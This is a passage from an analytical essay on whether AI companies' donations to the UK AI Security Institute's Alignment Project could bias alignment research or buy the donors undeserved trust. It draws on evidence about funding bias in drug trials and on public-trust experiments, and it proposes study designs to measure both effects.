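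An evaluation of a donor's model is much closer to a drug trial. OpenAI sells its models, so it would prefer a finding that they do not deceive users. Tests of a donor's safety method are also fairly close, since the donor may rely on that method when deciding whether to release a model. In both cases, the medical evidence is a good reason to expect some bias until someone shows otherwise.

Which result suits a donor depends on whose model is being tested. Lesser and colleagues allowed for the possibility that a dairy company would fund a study of soft drinks in the hope of an unfavorable result. Anthropic might likewise welcome a damaging evaluation of an OpenAI model. A finding that all advanced models are dangerous is harder to classify, because it could lead to limits on every developer but also help the one with the best reputation for safety.

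Many medical trials measure a surrogate endpoint, such as a blood test or a scan, instead of something patients notice, such as a stroke. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado found no significant difference by funding among drug trials that measured outcomes patients notice. Among trials that used surrogates, the ratio was 4.1 with company funding, 2.0 with mixed funding and 1.7 with non-profit funding. Alignment researchers also rely heavily on surrogates, using a model's benchmark score to stand in for its behaviour in real use. If funding affects their results, the choice of benchmark is a likely place to find the effect.

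It is hard to say whether the bias would be larger or smaller than in medicine. Drug companies often run the trials themselves, while a developer that gives through AISI is at least one step removed from the research. But drug trials have a public registry and fairly standard measures of success, whereas an alignment researcher has more freedom to choose the test, the model and the passing threshold.

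### What a study of alignment grants would have to measure

Simply comparing jointly financed projects with others could suggest bias where none exists. Suppose that 80% of projects testing new safety methods report good news for developers, whoever pays, and that 40% of projects testing finished models do. A joint fund supports 80 projects of the first type and 20 of the second, while a public fund supports 20 of the first and 80 of the second. Good news will then come from 72% of the joint fund's projects and 48% of the public fund's. That is an odds ratio of 2.8, the same as for mixed drug trials, even though no donor has influenced any result. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado's data show some sign of this problem. In their sample, 80% of the company trials tested drugs, compared with 38% of the non-profit ones, and the differences by funding were no longer significant once they excluded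 drug trials.

Comparing projects on the same topic would control for differences in topic, but not for differences between researchers. Someone who thinks current models are fairly safe may be more willing to take a developer's money, and more likely to get it. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company, and the same method would work for grants. It would also need a control group of similar researchers who never took the money, because the whole field may grow more optimistic or pessimistic as models change.

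A control group of researchers without company funding may be hard to find. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of journal editors and found that public records had captured only 14% of the years in which a company had funded them. If alignment research is similar, many researchers who appear independent have had company funding, which would make any real difference between the two groups look smaller.

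The study would therefore need information that the existing funds mostly don't publish:

- who paid for each project, how much, and whether in cash or credits
- each researcher's earlier company ties and published views
- whose model or method the project tested, if anyone's
- the results and the conclusions, rated separately by people who do not know the funder
- projects that ended without a publication

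AISI could also avoid most of the problem of comparing unlike researchers by using a lottery. After a panel had approved a list of projects, AISI could draw lots to decide which ones company money would pay for, and tell each team who its funder was. Any difference in conclusions too large to be due to chance would then be an effect of the money, although this comparison would not show whether donors had influenced the call for proposals or the panel. The donors would have to give up any say in which projects they paid for.

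The small number of projects is a bigger obstacle. A study would need about 80 projects in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between 16% and 35% in the drug trials. The Alignment Project's first round funded 60 in total, and many of those are theoretical work with no result that a donor would clearly prefer.

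## Whether a government partner makes company money look more trustworthy

People may trust an AI developer more when they see its name beside a government's, and legislators may treat it more leniently when they consider new rules, even if its money never affects an award or a finding. The best experiments on this question, which are about food and drug research, suggest that a company partner lowers people's trust in research and that a government partner does little to restore it. They did not measure what people thought of the company.

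### How a small gift could improve a company's reputation

People have reason to doubt a company that calls its own products safe, because it would say the same if they were dangerous. A government's praise is more credible, so a developer that wants to look responsible may gain more from helping to pay for a public programme than from spending the same money on its own safety researchers, whom few outsiders would notice.

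A company's gift need not be large to earn goodwill, since few readers of a press release compare amounts. Suppose one company gives a fund £6 million, another gives £1 million, and ministers thank both in the same sentence. If readers think equally well of both, the second company has earned six times as much goodwill per pound. In February 2026 the UK government named both OpenAI and Microsoft in the headline of its announcement but gave a figure only for OpenAI.

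Rules that keep a donor out of selection could make the gift more valuable to the donor. If the donor had picked the winners, critics could dismiss the whole fund as marketing, but a donor that stayed out can truthfully call the research independent. OpenAI's denial that it influenced selection addresses the charge that it steered the awards, but doesn't rebut the charge that it bought a reputation, and may even support it. The alcohol companies behind the American drinking trial wanted a public institute at its centre for a similar reason.

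A better reputation is a problem only if the company doesn't deserve it, so the argument depends on what people infer from the partnership as well as on whether their trust rises. People can correctly infer that OpenAI is willing to pay for outside research, because it did. But the grant is not evidence that its models are safe or that it needs no regulation.

### What defenders of the partnership can say

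Recognition may be a fair return for useful money. Universities name buildings after donors, and most people accept this if the donation does some good. If a line in a press release helps persuade a company to pay for a dozen projects, the public probably gets a good deal. This argument is strongest when the recognition is in proportion to the gift. The government could help readers judge this by publishing each donor's contribution next to its name, but it hasn't done so for most of the Alignment Project's backers.

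A public partnership can also expose a company to scrutiny. When OpenAI announced its grant, it acknowledged that nobody yet knows which approaches to alignment will keep working as AI advances. A legislator could quote that to argue for stricter rules. Grantees can also publish results that donors dislike, as the midtraining study showed. But giving to the fund does not oblige a developer to let AISI test its models. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had, for the second time in a month, declined to submit a model for testing.

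Some researchers think shared funding is the best way to protect trust in science. Kimin Eom of the Australian National University found in research in the United States that people trust scientists less when they learn of the scientists' financial motives. Eom told ANU Reporter (2024) that governments and universities may need ways to fund and manage research jointly with industry, rather than leave industry in complete control. *Conflicted and confused*, a 2021 article on British universities and industries that harm health, is more sceptical. It describes the UK government and UK Research and Innovation, one of the Alignment Project's backers, as enthusiastic about research partnerships with business, and argues that commercial interests often diverge from those of researchers and policymakers.

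### Adding a government agency to a company's research

In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017) tested whether the choice of partners changes how fair people expect research to be. They told 526 American adults about a planned study of the health effects of small amounts of trans fats in food. The possible partners were the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, the government's Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the non-profit Union of Concerned Scientists. Each participant read about one of the 15 possible combinations, chosen at random.

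Participants then rated seven statements on a seven-point scale, including one about whether the partners would hide important findings that did not suit them. Besley and colleagues averaged the answers into a fairness score. They repeated the experiment with 627 people, this time describing a study of genetically modified grain and naming the Food and Drug Administration as the government agency.

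| Partners | Fairness score, trans fats | Fairness score, modified grain |
|---|---|---|
| Kellogg's alone | 3.64 | 3.95 |
| Kellogg's and the government agency | 4.17 | 4.14 |
| Kellogg's and the non-profit | 4.18 | 4.01 |
| All four | 4.56 | 4.80 |
| Government agency alone | 4.91 | 4.97 |
| Agency, university and non-profit | 5.29 | 5.03 |

Across all the combinations, including Kellogg's lowered the score by 0.92 points in the first experiment and 0.73 in the second. Including the government agency made almost no difference (−0.02 and −0.03 points). Allowing for the margin of error, the agency could have added about 0.2 points on average, roughly a quarter of what Kellogg's took away. Including the non-profit raised the score by 0.41 and 0.27 points, less than half of what Kellogg's took away.

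A partnership could still help the company and hurt the government. In the trans fat experiment, research by Kellogg's scored 0.53 points higher when the agency joined, while research by the agency scored 0.74 points lower when Kellogg's joined. In the grain experiment, the company's research gained 0.19 points and the agency's lost 0.83. Each of these scores comes from only about 30 to 45 people, so the company's gains could easily be due to chance. The agency's losses are more believable because they fit the clear overall effect of including Kellogg's.

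The government agency did have one benefit in the trans fat experiment. Among people who thought the research equally fair, those who read that the agency was involved were somewhat more willing to use the results, for example in deciding what to eat. The effect was smaller in the grain experiment and could have been due to chance.

In a third experiment, 222 people explained their views of the trans fat partnership in their own words. 77% made a negative comment when Kellogg's was a partner, compared with 28% when it was not. About 30% of those who read about Kellogg's thought the other partners might restrain the company, but few were confident of this, and some thought it could easily manipulate the government agency.

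These results probably apply best to tests of a donor's own models, since participants knew that Kellogg's sold food and that it had an interest in the answer. They may apply less to a theorem about a hypothetical AI. The experiments also made the partners obvious, and Besley and colleagues excluded people who could not correctly identify them, whereas someone who reads about an alignment result in a newspaper may never learn who paid for it.

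Company money may reduce trust less when universities do the research. For *Understanding the impact of commercialization on public support for scientific research*, Critchley and Nicol (2009) surveyed 1,000 Australians by telephone about stem cell research. Support fell when private interests paid for the work, and fell further when a company carried it out instead of a public university. A developer may therefore get more credible research by funding outside researchers than by doing the work itself, even if government-funded research would be more credible still.

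### Whether strict rules restore trust

If safeguards make a company's gift more valuable, people should trust a partnership more when they hear about its safeguards. Besley, Zahry and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Conflict of interest mitigation procedures may have little influence*, again using the trans fat study. The possible partners were Kellogg's, Purdue and the Union of Concerned Scientists; none was a government agency. Some participants read about one of three safeguards: an arm's-length agreement to keep the other partners from influencing the university's researchers, an independent advisory board, or a promise to publish all data and analyses.

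In the first experiment, with 1,263 people, having Kellogg's as a partner lowered fairness ratings by about one point on the seven-point scale. The arm's-length agreement raised them by 0.42 points and the advisory board by 0.28. Open data raised them by 0.17, which could have been chance. In a second experiment, with 1,076 people, reading about one safeguard raised fairness ratings, but reading about two or three raised them no further.

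Besley, Zahry and colleagues call the benefit small, and in their models the safeguards explain only about 2% of the variation in people's answers. But the 0.42-point benefit is about two-fifths the size of the drop caused by the company's presence. This partly supports the claim that clean rules make company money look better, which is encouraging for a fund that wants people to believe its results. The Alignment Project's published rules are looser than the agreement in the experiment, so they might reassure people less.

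Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) asked a wider range of questions in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, which surveyed academic economists and a representative sample of 1,500 American adults. Participants rated how far they believed a paper's finding, then learned of a conflict of interest and said how it changed their trust. Trust fell by 28% on average, but this figure is rough because the researchers converted verbal answers into numbers, counting "somewhat" less trust as a 20% fall and "seriously" less as 50%.

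The amount of money made little difference. A $10,000 consulting fee from an interested company lowered trust in the paper by 37%, and a $1 million fee lowered it by 44%. Research grants lowered trust by 34% on average, less than fees did. If people react similarly to alignment research, a small amount of company money would reduce trust in a grantee almost as much as a large amount would.

Control over publication had a bigger effect. Trust fell by 52% when a company supplied private data and kept the right to review the paper, but rose by 12% when the company gave up that right. Barrios and colleagues studied data, not grants, but the gap is large enough to suggest an easy improvement for the Alignment Project. A public promise that no donor may review papers before publication could do more for grantees' credibility than the government's name does.

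### How doctors react to a company's name

Doctors can judge a study's methods for themselves, so they might care less about who paid for it. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and eight colleagues gave American internists summaries of invented trials of three invented drugs. As The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* explains, the summaries varied in how rigorous the trial was and in whether they named a large drug company, the public agency NIH or no funder. Of the 503 internists in the sample, 269 took part.

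The doctors recognised the better methods. But when trials were equally rigorous, they found the company-funded ones less credible and were less willing to act on them. They were about half as willing to prescribe a drug tested in a company-funded trial as one tested in an NIH-funded trial, according to Barrios and colleagues' summary. NEJM Clinician reported that the doctors had more confidence in the NIH-funded version than in either of the others. In the company-funded version, the lead author also had financial ties to the company, so the trial's funding may not explain the whole difference.

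None of the invented trials had both a company and the NIH as funders. The experiment therefore supports the idea that naming a government funder makes experts trust a study more, but it cannot show whether any of that trust would extend to a company that co-funded it.

Readers may be right to trust company-funded trials less, even when the methods look sound, because they cannot see whether the company withheld data, left trials unpublished or hired someone to write the text. The Incidental Economist makes this point but adds that nobody knows how much less to trust such trials, and that other funders may have conflicts of interest too.

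Other experiments found little or no loss of trust. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (2019), Dutch psychiatrists who learned that industry had funded a trial of an invented antipsychotic did not find it less reliable or relevant, despite their stated attitudes towards the drug industry. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (2014) found no evidence of a large effect on general practitioners' confidence in a trial's conclusions. The psychiatrists' results are a reason for caution about Barrios and colleagues' figures, because people asked directly whether a conflict lowers their trust may report a larger drop than their judgements would show.

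### What ministers and companies said about the Alignment Project

British ministers have presented the fund as good for the economy as well as for safety. At the launch in July 2025, the UK government said solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to adopting AI and preserve Britain's "competitive edge". Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, linked the fund to growth, better public services and skilled jobs. The government made a similar case in its February 2026 announcement, with faster medical scans as one example. David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, called the support of OpenAI and Microsoft "invaluable".

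The AI developers' statements were mostly about research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it was urgent to understand how increasingly intelligent systems work. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wanted independent teams to test different assumptions. The government's release quoted no one from Microsoft. John Davies of AWS came closest to the ministers' message, hoping for AI innovation "with trust at the forefront". Davies manages AWS's public-sector business in Britain and Germany, so governments are the customers whose trust matters most to his part of the business.

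OpenAI also used its announcement to defend "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing more capable systems gradually while strengthening the safeguards. It argues that this reveals problems early. People who want developers to prove that a system is safe before releasing it would disagree. AISI did not endorse OpenAI's approach by accepting the grant, but a casual reader could think it did after seeing both in the same announcement.

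The government also gains standing from the companies. It used both announcements to describe Britain as a world leader in AI, and contributions from the best-known developers make that claim easier to believe. It timed the second announcement for the end of an international AI summit in India. Ministers also have practical reasons to want these companies to look trustworthy. UKTN's *AI Security Institute launches Anthropic-backed alignment scheme* links to another UKTN report about a government deal with Anthropic to bring AI to public services, which would be harder to defend if voters distrusted Anthropic.

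Ministers have since repeated the arrangement on a larger scale for research on biological threats. In October 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government would give the laboratory £100 million and the two companies would add up to £200 million in credits and model access. On paper, the companies are contributing up to twice as much as the government, but none of it is cash. The laboratory shows that both sides still want to be seen working together, but it doesn't show that the Alignment Project led to it.

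### What journalists made of it

Some of the trade press gave the companies more credit than the published figures support. UKTN's headline called the Alignment Project "Anthropic-backed", although Anthropic was one of nine outside backers and nobody had published the value of its contribution. The article mostly repeated the government's announcement. In 2026, Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* also mostly repeated the government's account and quoted no critics. It introduced the two companies as the latest to back AISI itself, so a reader could conclude that OpenAI was supporting the body that tests its models. OpenAI's grant was for outside researchers.

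City AM was more sceptical. It questioned the fund's independence and warned that the government might be exaggerating its access to the companies' models, since the arrangements were voluntary. But it also described Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, and UK Research and Innovation, a public funder, as "industry players". If a business newspaper can confuse the backers, most of its readers probably could not say which of them are companies.

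Press coverage of the partnership therefore included some suspicion of the companies as well as some flattering headlines. None of these articles measures what readers thought afterwards.

### What would show that opinions changed

If a developer mentioned the Alignment Project in a safety report, a securities filing or testimony, that would show only that it expected the mention to help. There would be stronger evidence that the partnership made a donor look more trustworthy if a legislator dropped a proposed rule and gave the partnership as a reason, or if a poll found that trust in the donor rose after the announcement while trust in similar companies did not.

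A government partner may not make company money look much more trustworthy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites polling in which Americans preferred evaluation by independent experts to both company self-assessment and direct government testing. It also describes growing public scepticism about "safety-washing", or companies' efforts to look safer than they are. The researchers a developer pays may not improve its image much either. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) found in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* that American adults had a lower opinion of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general.

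An experiment could measure the government's effect directly by dividing people at random into four groups:

- The first reads a neutral description of an AI developer.
- The second also reads that the developer gave £5.6 million to university researchers.
- The third reads that it gave the same sum through a government fund.
- The fourth reads the third version with an added sentence saying that the developer had no say in the awards.

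Everyone then rates the developer, the research and the government, and says whether AI companies need stricter rules. Comparing the second and third groups shows the effect of the government partner, and comparing the third and fourth shows the effect of clean rules. If answers varied about as much as in Besley, Zahry and colleagues' first experiment, each group would need roughly 750 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-point difference on a seven-point scale.

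The question about regulation matters most. If the government's name made people like the developer more but didn't change their support for regulation, the company would have gained some goodwill with little harm to anyone else. If it reduced their support for regulation, the company would have spent a few million pounds and gained something far more valuable to it than the research.
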